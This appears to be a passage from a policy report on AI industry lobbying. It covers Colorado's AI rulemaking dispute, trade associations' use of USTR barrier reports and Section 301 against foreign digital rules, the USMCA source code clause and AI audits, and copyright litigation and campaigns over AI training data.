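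OpenAI and Anthropic have no known public position on either Colorado law. Neither sent a witness to the hearings on the 2025 and 2026 bills, and neither appears on the early list for SB 4. TechNet, which both had joined, asked for amendments in May and August 2025. The companies' silence may have been strategic, or they may have cared less about this law than about bills on frontier models.

By 2026 they had a specific reason to care less, because the new law exempts a general chatbot if no one markets, configures or intends it for consequential decisions and its usage policy forbids that use. A developer can meet the policy condition by adding a sentence to its policy. An employer that ranks applicants with the chatbot anyway probably still has duties under the law, because the exemption no longer applies once someone intends that use.

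### The dispute over the rules

The 2026 law left important details to Attorney General Phil Weiser, including what it means for AI to "materially influence" a decision. Weiser's office published draft rules on 11 August 2026 and set a hearing for 26 October (Colorado Attorney General, *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking*). The draft extended duties to "midstream" developers (Byte Back, 2026). A revised draft followed on 6 October.

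Jordan Crenshaw had lobbied against the 2024 bill for the US Chamber. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) proposed that obligations under the rules begin at least twelve months after the final version is published. If the rules were published in late December 2026, obligations would begin no earlier than late December 2027, almost two years after the original law's start date. Crenshaw suggested a grace period or staged deadlines as alternatives.

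Weiser's office had offered to focus on "egregious and intentional violations" while companies adjusted. Crenshaw replied that the promise would not bind future enforcement. That is a fair point, but writing the promise into the rules, as Crenshaw also suggested, would address much of it without another year's delay.

The Chamber also objected to the revised draft's presumption that software materially influenced a decision if the decision-maker saw its output about the person and the decision agrees with that output. The company can rebut this presumption, for example by showing that the decision-maker independently reviewed substantial information. Crenshaw argued that the presumption mistakes correlation for causation.

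Arithmetic supports part of this objection. Suppose the software and a recruiter each reject 80 percent of applicants, and the recruiter sees the scores but ignores them. If their judgements are unrelated, they will still agree in 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68 percent of cases, so agreement in one case is weak evidence of influence. But the employer knows what the recruiter reviewed and the applicant doesn't, which is a good reason to make the employer produce the evidence. Without the presumption, employers could more easily use the defence that critics feared Workday's "controlling factor" clause would allow.

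Crenshaw also wanted companies to disclose categories of data sources instead of naming each source, and to withhold scores when people ask for their data. A rejected applicant might then learn that an employer had used "public records" but not which database contained a mistake.

Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window* reported that banking and other business groups joined technology companies in pressing for changes on the day of the hearing. EPIC, the Consumer Federation of America and the children's advocacy group Fairplay asked for stronger rules. Kara Williams, a lawyer for EPIC, testified that many of the draft rules would let deployers "continue to avoid responsibility".

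Weiser does not appear to have published final rules by early December 2026. On 20 November, Zweifel-Keegan (2026) still treated 1 January as the start of compliance in *A view from DC*. The law firm Davis Polk, in *Colorado repeals and replaces landmark AI Act* (2026), wrote that the law would take effect then "provided" the attorney general had finished the rules, but the act contains no such condition. If the rules are late, companies will have to start sending notices without an official explanation of which decisions require them.

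## How do associations use trade policy against foreign digital rules?

When a foreign government writes digital rules, an association can also ask the US government to press for changes, whereas in Colorado the US Chamber of Commerce could only ask state officials to change their draft rules. Every autumn, the Office of the US Trade Representative (USTR), which negotiates trade agreements for the president, asks which foreign laws hold back American exports. On 28 October 2026, CCIA (2026) responded with a list of 778 barriers in 76 countries.

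### From a complaint to a tariff

The process has four steps, though the government can skip some of them.

1. USTR invites comments. For the 2026 report, USTR (2025) published its request in mid-September 2025 and accepted answers until 30 October.
2. USTR writes the National Trade Estimate (NTE) report, a country-by-country list of foreign trade barriers. It also draws on other agencies and US embassies, and must send the report to the president and Congress by 31 March, as USTR (2026) explains.
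3. The government raises the listed rules in trade talks. The listing has no legal force, but it tells the other country what Washington is likely to ask for.
4. USTR can open an investigation under Section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974. If it finds that a foreign practice breaks a trade agreement, or is unreasonable or discriminatory and burdens US commerce, it can impose tariffs, with no maximum rate. A company or association can petition for an investigation, and USTR can also start one itself.

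A practice can be "unreasonable" under Section 301 without breaking any agreement. The NTE report is similarly broad, covering government measures that "distort or undermine fair competition", according to *impact of reciprocal trade agreements examined in annual trade barrier report* by the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg. An association therefore doesn't have to show that a foreign AI law is illegal.

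This tactic needs a sympathetic government, and similar complaints had quite different results under two presidents. In October 2023 the Biden administration stopped supporting several digital trade clauses at the World Trade Organization, saying it wanted room to regulate technology companies at home. The next NTE report left out many digital rules that the industry had complained about. SIIA called it "disappointing". Under Donald Trump, USTR took up digital rules again, and CCIA (2026) welcomed the 2026 report.

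A submission can also be useful after the report comes out. For example, a Section 301 file at USTR has as an exhibit a letter that the Consumer Technology Association (2025) wrote for the 2026 report.

### The AI rules on CCIA's list

In its 2026 submission, CCIA objects to new digital taxes and to copyright changes that restrict AI training. The previous year, it argued against individual AI rules in a submission of more than 260 pages, *Comments of the Computer & Communications Industry Association Regarding Foreign Trade Barriers* (2025).

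| Rule | What CCIA objected to in 2025 |
|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Summaries of training data could reveal trade secrets; duties of developers and deployers are unclear; fines can reach 7 percent of global turnover |
| Korea's AI Basic Act | Thresholds based on computing power could fall mainly on US companies; some foreign companies need a local agent; officials can open investigations too easily |
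| Copyright | Brazil's proposed licences for training data, and debates in Australia, Canada, Korea and the UK |
| Data rules | EU privacy law and the EU Data Act; Korea's limits on sending personal data and maps abroad |
| Disclosure rules in general | Governments could force companies to reveal source code, algorithms, model weights and training data |

The US Chamber has since also targeted the EU's proposed Cloud and AI Development Act. In June 2026, Heiber, Torres and Bradley (2026) argued in *Europe's Tech Sovereignty Gamble* that the act could sideline American suppliers and raise costs.

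Associations have also raised several of these objections against state bills. CCIA told USTR that Korea's law doesn't distinguish clearly between developers and deployers, and could make developers liable for uses they can't control. Associations said much the same about California's AB 1018. But CCIA also told USTR that large AI developers are "disproportionately U.S.-based", which made the law's drafting a trade issue.

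### Following one complaint into the report

In May 2025, Korea's science ministry invited only Korean companies to bid to supply high-performance chips for AI. CCIA said in its October filing that suppliers had invested because they expected an open competition after earlier talks with the ministry. It asked USTR to enforce Korea's procurement commitments.

USTR's March 2026 report had a new section on AI infrastructure procurement that cited the same tender, according to Asia Economy's *Three More Pages on Korea's Digital Barriers*. The summary of Korea's barriers had grown from seven pages to ten. Both documents also included a complaint about Korean bills that would make services such as Netflix and YouTube pay network usage fees to internet providers for carrying their traffic. KEI's *Q1 2026 U.S.-Korea Trade, Investment, and Diplomacy Ledger* (2026) quotes USTR on these fees.

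| Subject | CCIA, October 2025 | USTR, March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI chip tender | Korea should remove the "domestic companies only" requirement | New section saying that Korea had limited the bids |
| Network usage fees | A bill would "effectively mandate" paid contracts between foreign content companies and internet providers | Bills would "mandate foreign content providers to pay network usage fees" |

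The similar wording doesn't show that USTR copied CCIA. USTR had criticised the fees before, and CCIA's filing quotes USTR's 2024 report saying that they could strengthen an "oligopoly" of Korean internet providers, so CCIA was partly repeating the government's own argument. When CCIA welcomed the 2026 report, it also described the contents using its own category names, such as "asymmetric platform regulation" and "forced revenue transfers for digital news", so its summary doesn't establish which terms USTR used.

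The tender is better evidence of influence because USTR had no section on the subject before CCIA complained. But USTR could have learned of the rule without CCIA, since US embassies also report to it, the suppliers could have contacted it themselves, and a rule that openly excludes foreign companies isn't hard to find.

Korea's trade ministry responded to the report by promising further consultations, according to *South Korea signals continued engagement after US flags data, platform concerns* (Lee, 2026). In *The United States Sets Its Sights on Korea's AI Infrastructure* (2026), the Korean journalist Kim rejected the charge of discrimination.

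### Would a source code clause block AI audits?

A trade agreement can bind a government, while a listing in the NTE report can only put pressure on it. The digital trade chapter of the US-Mexico-Canada Agreement (USMCA), in force since July 2020, has some of the strictest terms. Article 19.11 forbids restrictions on sending data across borders for business unless they are necessary for a legitimate public policy goal, and Article 19.12 forbids governments from requiring companies to use local computing facilities.

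Article 19.16 covers source code, the instructions that programmers write. A government may not demand access to the source code of software owned by someone from another member country, or to "an algorithm expressed in that source code", as a condition of selling or using the software. The agreement defines an algorithm as "a defined sequence of steps, taken to solve a problem or obtain a result".

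The second paragraph makes an exception for regulators and courts, which may require a company to hand over code "for a specific investigation, inspection, examination, enforcement action, or judicial proceeding" if they protect it from unauthorised disclosure.

Critics of the clause fear it would prevent outsiders from checking AI systems for discrimination or safety problems before anyone is harmed. They point out that the exception covers a "regulatory body", while many AI laws would rely on private auditors, and that a "specific" investigation may not include routine checks of every system. Supporters reply that "inspection" and "examination" are broad words, and that companies need protection from governments that would pass their code to local competitors.

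The answer depends on what an audit requires:

| What the law requires before a company may sell an AI system | Probable result under Article 19.16 |
|---|---|
| An auditor tests the system by giving it inputs and checking the outputs | Allowed, because no one needs the code |
| A regulator sees the code while investigating a particular system | Allowed, with safeguards |
| A regulator inspects the code of every system | Disputed, because the inspections may not be "specific" |
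| A private auditor sees the code | Probably forbidden, unless another exception applies |
| An auditor gets the model's weights | Unclear |

Weights are the numbers a model learns in training. The agreement doesn't define source code, and it's hard to call billions of learned numbers instructions written by a programmer. CCIA's own filing lists source code, algorithms and model weights separately. If the clause doesn't cover weights, it protects the most valuable part of a modern AI model less than either side tends to assume.

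The agreement also has general exceptions, taken from the World Trade Organization's rules on services, for measures necessary to protect life, health or privacy. To use them, a government would have to show that an audit was necessary, which is difficult if tests that don't require access to the code would work nearly as well.

The hiring software audits that associations fought in California could mostly avoid the problem, because an auditor can test a system without seeing its source code. The auditor can send it thousands of invented applications that differ only in the applicant's race or age and compare the scores. Source code matters more when an auditor suspects that a system recognises tests and behaves differently during them, or when a company won't explain how a score affects a decision.

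Article 19.16 binds only the US, Mexico and Canada, so it can't block the EU AI Act or Korea's law. The EU act would probably fit the exception anyway, since authorities can see a high-risk system's code only on a reasoned request, after other ways of checking the system have proved insufficient. But the clause could matter within the US. If a state required private auditors to see source code, Canada could object on behalf of a Canadian developer such as Cohere. OpenAI couldn't use the clause against an American state, because it isn't a foreign company there.

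The three governments had to review the whole agreement in July 2026. Asia Economy reported that the review was among USTR's main priorities for the year. If all three approve an extension, the agreement runs for another 16 years. Otherwise they review it every year, and it expires in 2036. The source code clause therefore stays in force for now even without an extension, unless a country withdraws, which takes six months' notice.

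### What the courts left of the tariff threat

Many of Trump's tariff threats in 2025 relied on a 1977 emergency powers law, which seemed to let the president impose tariffs almost immediately. On 20 February 2026, the Supreme Court ruled in *Learning Resources v. Trump* that the law doesn't authorise tariffs. Trump ended some tariffs that day and ordered a temporary import surcharge under Section 122 of the Trade Act, according to documents listed by JETRO (2026), Japan's trade promotion agency. Section 122 allows a surcharge of at most 15 percent, for up to 150 days unless Congress extends it.

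Section 301 allows higher tariffs for longer, which made it more useful to the government. It also requires an investigation, and because USTR has to support its findings with evidence, associations' detailed lists of barriers became more useful too. In November 2026, USTR (2026) ruled against 14 economies at once. The EU and Korea were among them, and the proposed tariffs were 18 to 35 percent for several economies, according to EconoTimes' *USTR Proposes Tariffs on 14 Economies as Markets Slide* (2026). That case concerned excess manufacturing capacity, not digital rules, but Washington can still offer to lower tariffs imposed for one reason in exchange for concessions on another.

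### Canada, Korea and the EU under pressure

Canada gave way fastest. It had adopted a 3 percent tax on large digital companies' revenue from Canadian users, with the first payments due on 30 June 2025. Trump broke off trade talks on 27 June, and two days later Canada said it would drop the tax. The timing is strong evidence that this pressure worked, but weaker evidence of lobbying's influence. Associations had kept the issue in front of the government, but they had complained for years without stopping the tax.

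In May 2026, Canada's broadcasting regulator required large foreign streaming services to contribute 15 percent of their Canadian revenue to local content, up from 5 percent. The government ordered the regulator to reconsider in June and later promised to replace the original 5 percent with C$600 million a year of public money (Balbontin and Nagrath 2026). *Comments of ITIF*, a submission by the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, attributes the backlash largely to American pressure. If Canada keeps the promise, taxpayers will pay for content that the streaming services would have helped to fund.

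Korea made promises but kept more of its rules. In April 2025, CCIA urged Seoul to use a 90-day pause in US tariffs to bring its digital rules closer to American standards (Asia Economy's *US CCIA Urges South Korea to Adjust 'Digital Regulations' as Non-Tariff Barriers*). It also wanted Korea to ease and postpone AI requirements and stop work on its platform competition bill. On 19 August, days before a summit between the US and Korean presidents, six groups including CCIA and the US Chamber wrote to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick (Asia Economy's *Six Organizations Including CCIA Send Letter to US Secretary of Commerce*). In the letter, they asked for a Korean commitment to delay the AI law or its enforcement (CCIA 2025).

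That November, Korea promised Washington that its digital rules, including those on platforms and network fees, would not discriminate against US companies. The AI law still took effect on schedule on 22 January 2026, as the International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act* notes, but Korea said it would wait at least a year before imposing fines. That gave the associations part of the delay they wanted, although Korean start-ups had also worried about being ready in time. By October 2026, Balbontin and Nagrath were urging USTR to check whether Korea was keeping its promise and warning about new bills to control delivery platforms' prices.

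In August 2025, the EU confirmed in a joint statement with the US that it would not adopt network usage fees. CCIA said US pressure appeared to have "materially helped", but worried that a new system for settling disputes between telecoms companies and online services would bring the fees back under another name.

The EU has kept its larger digital laws. In July 2026, US lawmakers asked Trump to open a Section 301 investigation into the Digital Markets Act, which restricts the largest platforms, and the Digital Services Act, which covers harmful content (Stanciuc, *US lawmakers press Trump to open trade probe into EU tech rules*, 2026). Later that month, Trump said the US would investigate the EU over fines on technology companies (CBS News, *Trump says U.S. will investigate EU trade practices*, 2026). In late October, Balbontin and Nagrath were still recommending a Section 301 case if negotiations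 failed, so Trump's announcement may not have led to a formal investigation. Trump has also threatened a 100 percent tariff on EU countries that plan new digital services taxes (Law360, *Trump Threatens 100% Tariff For EU Nations Planning DSTs*).

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying the rules for high-risk systems in the AI Act, the EU law that matters most to AI developers. CCIA had mentioned the industry's request for a delay in its filing a few weeks earlier. But European companies including Airbus, ASML and Mistral had also asked for a two-year pause that July, so the proposal can't be credited to American trade pressure alone.

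### What foreign governments hear

CCIA changes its argument for different audiences. On 27 October 2026 it encouraged Lithuania, which will soon chair meetings of EU governments, to cut red tape and resist protectionism (CCIA's *Lithuania Encouraged to Resist Tech Protectionism and Deliver on EU Simplification* (2026)). The next day it sent USTR its list of barriers, this time arguing about lost market access.

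The contrast was sharper in Korea. When the science ministry was drafting detailed rules under the AI law, CCIA (2025) asked for more precise definitions and changes to the rules on transparency and impact assessments. In a public statement that October, CCIA (2025) called the same draft one of several measures that "unduly target and discriminate against U.S. firms". The two statements are compatible, since a badly drafted rule can also burden foreign firms unfairly. But a Korean official who read only the technical comments might not have known that CCIA was also asking Washington to treat the draft as a trade problem.

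Large developers have often been more accommodating in public than the associations. Google, Amazon, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic all signed the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI models in 2025. When Google signed, it said it was still concerned that the AI Act and the code could slow AI development in Europe. Meta refused to sign and said Europe was going in the wrong direction on AI.

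Google, Amazon and Meta all supported CCIA that year. Meta's position differed little, if at all, from CCIA's. Google's was milder, but a company can promise to follow a law's code of practice and still hope that its association gets the law changed. Signing the code also gives a developer an accepted way to show that it is complying. The comparison doesn't apply to OpenAI or Anthropic, since neither is known to belong to CCIA.

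Associations also help shield companies from retaliation here. Google needs approvals and government customers in Korea and Europe, and it could anger officials in both places by asking Trump for tariffs in its own name. But the companies' public restraint doesn't show what they tell USTR in private.

### When does a rule single out US companies?

Associations have the strongest case against a foreign rule when it depends on nationality or something close to it. Korea's chip tender excluded foreign bidders outright. Canada requires contributions from streaming services that have at least C$25 million in Canadian revenue and no link to a Canadian broadcaster, and most of those services are American.

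Even the Canadian case is less clear than the rise from 5 to 15 percent suggests. The regulator also lowered the share that Canadian broadcasters must spend from 30–45 percent to 25 percent, which is still above 15 percent. Balbontin and Nagrath reply that broadcasters can largely meet this requirement with programmes they already make. Whether the rule is fair therefore depends on how much broadcasters would have spent without it, which the percentages don't show.

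Associations also argue that a neutral rule can discriminate in practice. Korea's privacy law allows fines of up to 3 percent of global revenue. Suppose two companies each have $1 billion of sales in Korea. A Korean company that sells nothing abroad faces a maximum fine of $30 million, but an American company with another $99 billion of sales elsewhere faces $3 billion. CCIA complains, correctly, that this formula exposes foreign companies to far more risk. But a $30 million limit might not deter a company with $100 billion in revenue, and the formula would treat Samsung, which sells most of its products abroad, the same way as Apple.

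Balbontin and Nagrath counted $21.7 billion in foreign fines on US technology companies between 2018 and July 2026. They also found that Korea's competition authority fined US companies 21 times as much on average as Korean ones between 2016 and 2025. The gap persisted when they excluded cases about abuse of a dominant position, so those cases alone don't explain it. But a higher average doesn't show that Korea punishes US companies more harshly for the same conduct. A few very large cases can raise an average a great deal. Testing for harsher treatment would require comparing companies with similar sales and violations.

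The consumer group Public Citizen rejects the whole approach. Its *Comments to the United States Trade Representative* (2025) calls the NTE report "a value judgment" about which public policies the US supports, and objects that the report has long included measures that don't openly discriminate. On this view, a privacy or AI safety law doesn't become protectionist just because the largest companies it covers are American. The EU AI Act also applies to France's Mistral, and the Digital Markets Act covers ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok.

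The thresholds in AI laws support Public Citizen's reply. CCIA told USTR that computing power and business size are "inaccurate risk proxies" and listed rules based on them as threats to trade. But New York's and California's legislatures used the same kinds of threshold in the RAISE Act and SB 53. CCIA opposed both bills too, so it has consistently objected to this way of regulating AI, whichever government does it. In the Korean case, it could ask Washington to treat that objection as a trade dispute.

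## What do associations want on copyright and training data?

Developers train language models on copies of books, news articles, song lyrics and web pages, often millions of them. Copyright law normally requires permission to copy a work, so developers need either a licence or a rule that allows the copying. In the United States, technology associations argue that such a rule already exists. Abroad, they have mostly had to ask governments to write one, and CCIA also complained to US trade officials about countries that might refuse.

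### Two ways to excuse copying

The American rule is fair use. Courts weigh four factors, which Reed Smith's *When Standards Become Law, Fair Use Kicks In* sets out:

1. The purpose and character of the use, including whether it is "transformative", meaning that it serves a new purpose.
2. The nature of the original work, since factual works get less protection than creative ones.
3. How much the user copied.
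4. The effect on the market for the original.

No single factor decides the matter, so a developer may learn whether its copying was legal only after someone sues.

Many other countries list permitted uses in advance. A text and data mining exception lets people copy works to analyse them by computer. Japan and Singapore have broad exceptions that cover commercial use and give authors no general right to refuse. Under the European Union's exception for commercial mining, adopted in 2019, developers need a licence if the rights holder has opted out, for example with a machine-readable notice on a website.

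An opt-out only partly protects authors, because a novelist can put a notice on her own website but not on a stranger's website that quotes three chapters of her book.

### What the groups asked Washington for

The main AI developers have a coalition, AI Progress, that works only on copyright and training data. Its *Request for Information on the Development of an Artificial Intelligence Action Plan* (2025) lists its members as Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, Meta, Midjourney, Microsoft and OpenAI. AI Progress is a 501(c)(4), but unlike many such groups it discloses its members.

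In March 2025, AI Progress asked the White House to affirm that training on publicly available works is fair use. It also asked officials to reject statutory licensing, in which the law lets developers use works at a set price, and to prohibit governments from making companies disclose datasets. It argued that a licensing system would require payment for billions of works, many of them anonymous or unclaimed.

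CCIA, BSA and the Chamber of Progress had also defended fair use during the US Copyright Office's 2023 inquiry. BSA was the most accommodating, and supported automated tools that would let owners signal that they did not want their websites used for training. The Chamber of Progress has been blunter. In *Undermining Fair Use Would Hinder Creativity and Competition*, its copyright director, Adam Eisgrau, said that a licensing regime "would seriously compromise creativity, competition, and existing bedrock copyright law".

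In October 2025, the Chamber of Progress asked President Trump for an executive order directing the Justice and Commerce Departments to back fair use in court, oppose large class actions and challenge "heavily compounded" damages, according to Bloomberg Law's *Big Tech Group Urges Trump to Intervene in AI Copyright Suits* (2025). If that failed, the Chamber wanted legislation to limit damages. It estimated that AI companies could owe up to $1.5 trillion (Dayen, *Progressive Tech Group Asks Trump to Block AI Copyright Cases*, 2025). Three of the Chamber's past or current backers, Google, Meta and Midjourney, were defendants in AI copyright suits.

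The writer Cory Doctorow told Dayen that the Chamber was trying to "conflate" the claim that analysing a work infringes copyright, which Doctorow rejects, with the claim that downloading a pirated copy does, which he accepts. Limits on class actions and damages would have helped defendants facing either claim.

In 2026 the Justice Department backed the developers in court, telling the judge in the OpenAI litigation that training on copyrighted text is, by itself, a highly transformative fair use. Lowenstein Sandler's *US Government Backs Fair Use for AI Training in OpenAI Copyright Litigation* contrasts this with the Copyright Office's May 2025 report, in which fair use depended on where the works came from, what the model produced and whether licences were available. The Chamber can't take much credit for the filing, because Trump had already said in July 2025 that developers could not be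 expected to pay for everything their models learn from. The filing also gave the Chamber less than it wanted on piracy, because it treated how a company acquired the works as a separate issue.

The TRAIN Act, one of several disclosure bills Congress has considered, would let a copyright owner who believes in good faith that a developer used her work obtain a subpoena for the training records. California already requires developers to publish a general summary of their training data. AI Progress argues that forced disclosure would reveal confidential methods to foreign competitors and might help people attack the models. That is a reasonable objection to publishing a full dataset, but a weaker one to telling an author whether her own book is in it. Without that information, authors may not know that they have a claim or something to license.

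### The briefs in the main training cases

A judge may ignore an amicus brief because the association filing it is not a party to the case. But the brief lets the association describe how a ruling could affect a whole industry, and it gives the side it supports extra pages of argument.

| Case | Associations supporting the developer | Defendant's known ties to them | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thomson Reuters v. Ross | CCIA, Chamber of Progress, NetChoice | None | Ross lost on appeal, September 2026 |
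| Bartz v. Anthropic | TechNet, AI Progress, CCIA, Consumer Technology Association, Engine; NetChoice separately | Anthropic joined TechNet and AI Progress | Settled for $1.5 billion |
| Concord v. Anthropic | CCIA, AI Progress, NetChoice | Anthropic is in AI Progress | Argued October 2026 |
| Mosaic (authors v. Databricks) | CCIA, AI Progress, NetChoice; Chamber of Progress with the Electronic Frontier Foundation | None | Hearing due 18 December 2026 |
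| New York Times v. OpenAI and Microsoft | AI Progress, CCIA, Chamber of Progress; BSA with library groups and others | OpenAI and Microsoft are in AI Progress and BSA; the Chamber named OpenAI as a partner | No ruling by 2 November 2026 |

The associations make the same basic case each time. CCIA (2026) summarised it in the music publishers' suit over Claude: copyright exists to promote progress, training is transformative because it analyses works for patterns, and copyright does not protect anyone from competition.

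The associations also reuse wording across briefs. *Amicus Brief of CCIA, AI Progress & NetChoice* (2026), filed in that suit in April, has the same first two headings as the brief that CCIA, AI Progress and NetChoice (2026) filed for Databricks in August. The August brief describes training as "among the most clearly transformative uses a court has been asked to evaluate", and CCIA's later brief for OpenAI includes the same sentence.

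Federal appeal rules require most outside groups that file a brief to state whether a party's lawyers wrote any of it and to name anyone who gave money for it, apart from the group itself, its lawyers and members that aren't parties to the case. Ordinary membership dues don't count. TechNet et al.'s *Brief of TechNet, AI Progress, Computer & Communications Industry Association* (2025) could therefore truthfully state that only the groups and their lawyers had paid for it, even though it supported Anthropic, which pays dues to TechNet.

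Groups don't have to disclose which other companies their lawyers represent. Eric Tuttle of the law firm Wilson Sonsini signed the August brief for Databricks. According to Dayen, Tuttle was representing Google in its own training case in 2025 and had co-written an earlier brief for Anthropic that the Chamber of Progress and NetChoice led. Google supports CCIA and NetChoice and belongs to AI Progress. A judge who read only the usual disclosure would not learn of Tuttle's connection to Google. Few lawyers specialise in the subject, so the connection doesn't show that Google asked for any of the briefs.

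The associations' brief for Anthropic was about procedure. They asked the Ninth Circuit to review an order that let millions of authors sue as one class. They warned that with up to seven million claimants and damages of up to $150,000 per work, Anthropic's liability could exceed the annual output of Switzerland. Multiplying those figures gives $1.05 trillion. The settlement later that month covered about 482,000 works, and Anthropic agreed to pay roughly $3,100 for each. The maximum for that many works would have been about $72 billion, and the $150,000 maximum per work applies only to wilful infringement. Even so, $72 billion was more than Anthropic could have paid, so the associations were right about the pressure to settle.

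They also argued that fair use has to be judged separately for each work, which would make a class action unsuitable. Five months before signing that brief, AI Progress had told the White House that training "must ultimately be considered fair use as a matter of law". Lawyers often argue in the alternative, but if fair use depends on the individual book, the government can't sensibly declare all training fair.

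### What the courts have decided

Skadden's *Fair Use and AI Training* (2025) describes two rulings that federal judges in California issued within two days of each other in June 2025. In Bartz, William Alsup held that training Claude on books was fair use, but that building a permanent library of pirated books was not. In Kadrey v. Meta, Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta because the plaintiffs had offered too little evidence of harm. *Training on Trial* (2026) notes that Chhabria did not treat the use of pirated copies as decisive.

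Chhabria also took seriously a theory called market dilution. For example, users of a model trained on romance novels might publish 10,000 new ones. Even if none copied a protected passage, readers might buy them instead of the originals. Authors argue that this harms their market under the fourth fair use factor, because the model could not have produced the new novels without their books. The associations reply that copyright has never protected novelists against competition from other novels. In their August brief, they accurately told the Databricks judge that two courts had found training to be fair use, but the introduction omitted Chhabria's view that training without permission would be unlawful in many circumstances.

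The first appeal court to rule on AI training rejected the associations' position. Ross Intelligence, a start-up that has since closed, built a legal search engine using Westlaw's headnotes, which are Thomson Reuters' short summaries of points of law. CCIA (2025) said all four fair use factors "clearly" favoured Ross. On 29 September 2026 the Third Circuit disagreed. Montgomery-Reeves (2026), in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. Ross Intelligence Inc*, explained that Ross had wanted to compete directly with Westlaw and used the headnotes for a very similar purpose.

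Ross's system only returned passages from existing court opinions, so the ruling may not carry over to chatbots that write new text. Writing for the Copyright Alliance, which represents rights holders, Madigan (2026) argued in *Fair Use Analysis in ‘Thomson Reuters’ Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried* that it should. Developers whose chatbots answer legal questions have some reason to worry, but those whose models write computer code have less, because their product is very different from headnotes.

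The song lyrics case against Anthropic is harder to predict. The judge seemed open to the company's defence on 21 October, according to Law360's *Anthropic's Lyric 'Mash Up' May Be Fair Use, Judge Says*. Nine days later she called its arguments "slippery" and complained that she could not get clear answers about the outputs (Law360's *'I Can't Get An Answer'*). In November a court dismissed the publishers' claims over another 20,000 songs but allowed them to try again.

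### The campaigns abroad

Associations have done worse with foreign governments than with the Trump administration.

| Place | What the technology side wanted | Result |
|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | techUK and CCIA: an exception for commercial mining. OpenAI: a broad one | The government dropped its proposed opt-out exception as its preferred option in March 2026 and left the law unchanged |
| Australia | Tech Council of Australia: a mining exception | The government ruled it out in October 2025 and asked an advisory group to examine paid licensing |
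| India | Nasscom, the Indian technology association, and BSA: a mining exception | A government committee proposed a compulsory licence in December 2025; it was still a proposal when comments closed in February 2026 |
| European Union | CCIA: keep the 2019 exception | The exception remains, with added duties under the AI Act |

In 2022 the British government proposed a copyright exception with no opt-out, then withdrew it after musicians and publishers objected. Its December 2024 consultation offered an opt-out as a compromise, along with more transparency about training data. OpenAI thought opt-outs had caused practical problems in Europe, and more than 1,000 musicians released a silent album in protest at the plan. In the online survey, 88 percent of respondents wanted developers to be required to get a licence in every case, and 3 percent chose the government's plan. The respondents weren't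 a representative sample of the public, but the result made it difficult for ministers to call the plan a compromise.

Australia's Productivity Commission, which advises the government on economic policy, raised the idea of a copyright exception for AI training in August 2025. Scott Farquhar, who chaired the Tech Council, had argued that an exception could bring in billions of dollars of investment. The Attorney-General, Michelle Rowland, rejected the idea less than three months after the commission raised it. Australia has no general fair use rule, so the rejection left developers with much less freedom to train on copyrighted work than they have in the US.

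Under India's proposal, developers could train on any work they had lawfully accessed, and authors could not refuse. Once developers started making money from the model, they would pay a share of their revenue to a central body. Nasscom, which had a seat on the committee, formally dissented and asked for a copyright exception with an opt-out instead. Under the proposal, developers would not have to find each author, a problem AI Progress raised in Washington. The central body would still have to find them, and someone would have to set the relative value of different kinds of work, such as poems and software manuals.

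In Europe, the associations are defending an opt-out that they would rather not have in the US. The AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to respect opt-outs and publish a summary of their training data. In November 2025, a Munich court ruled that the exception did not cover song lyrics that OpenAI's models had memorised. In March 2026, the European Parliament passed a non-binding resolution calling for fair payment for creators. Reopening the 2019 law could leave developers worse off, so CCIA has good reason not to seek changes to it.

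### Who disagrees with whom

Anthropic contradicted TechNet over California's AI safety bill, but it agrees with its associations on fair use. PayAuthors' *Anthropic asks for summary judgment against the music publishers* (2026) records Anthropic's argument that training on lyrics is fair use and that users are responsible if Claude reproduces any. OpenAI and Google also defend fair use in their own names. Associations can do little to conceal the companies' position, since the lawsuits already name them, but they add other voices in support of it.

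In October 2026, OpenAI published extracts from 20 filings that supported it. *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (Rijo, 2026) lists AI Progress, BSA and the Chamber of Progress among the sources, all groups that OpenAI has joined or funded. But the list also includes library associations, the American Council of the Blind and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group that often fights large technology companies. OpenAI left out a filing from the Wikimedia Foundation, which thought that training was probably fair but that reproducing web pages in ChatGPT's answers probably was not.

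Some association members have interests on both sides. Amazon belongs to AI Progress, but it also makes films and agreed in 2025 to pay the New York Times to use its content in AI. Adobe, a BSA member, markets its Firefly image models as safe for businesses because it trained them on licensed and public domain pictures. A ruling that AI training doesn't require a licence would weaken that selling point.

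Microsoft's position is more mixed. *Chamber of Progress asks for blank check for Big Tech* (2025), from the publishers' association Digital Content Next, calls the Chamber of Progress's request a "blank check" for Silicon Valley and cites Microsoft as a technology company that disagrees. But Microsoft is also a member of AI Progress and a defendant in the New York Times case. It can want to pay publishers in future while denying that it owed them anything in the past.

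Rights holders have their own trade associations, which don't represent every author either. The Recording Industry Association of America, the National Music Publishers' Association and six other groups filed a brief against Anthropic on market harm, according to their law firm, Pryor Cashman. Authors Alliance, which represents writers who want their work to reach more readers, criticised the Ross ruling in *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) and supported OpenAI.

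### Does a licensing deal contradict the fair use argument?

In 2024, OpenAI signed deals with news publishers while the Chamber of Progress launched "Generate and Create", a campaign for the right to train AI without permission, as Disconnect pointed out. Warner Music later settled its suits against the AI music companies Suno and Udio and planned joint services with them, according to PYMNTS.

The developers' best answer is that a licence often buys more than permission to train. It can include paywalled articles, clean files, the right to show passages in a chatbot's answers, or an end to a lawsuit. A company may also pay because it isn't sure it would win in court. The Supreme Court said in *Campbell v. Acuff-Rose Music* (1994) that asking for permission does not weaken a fair use defence. Counting lost training fees as harm is also circular, because authors are entitled to those fees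 only if training isn't fair use. Alsup and Chhabria both rejected the authors' claims for lost training fees.

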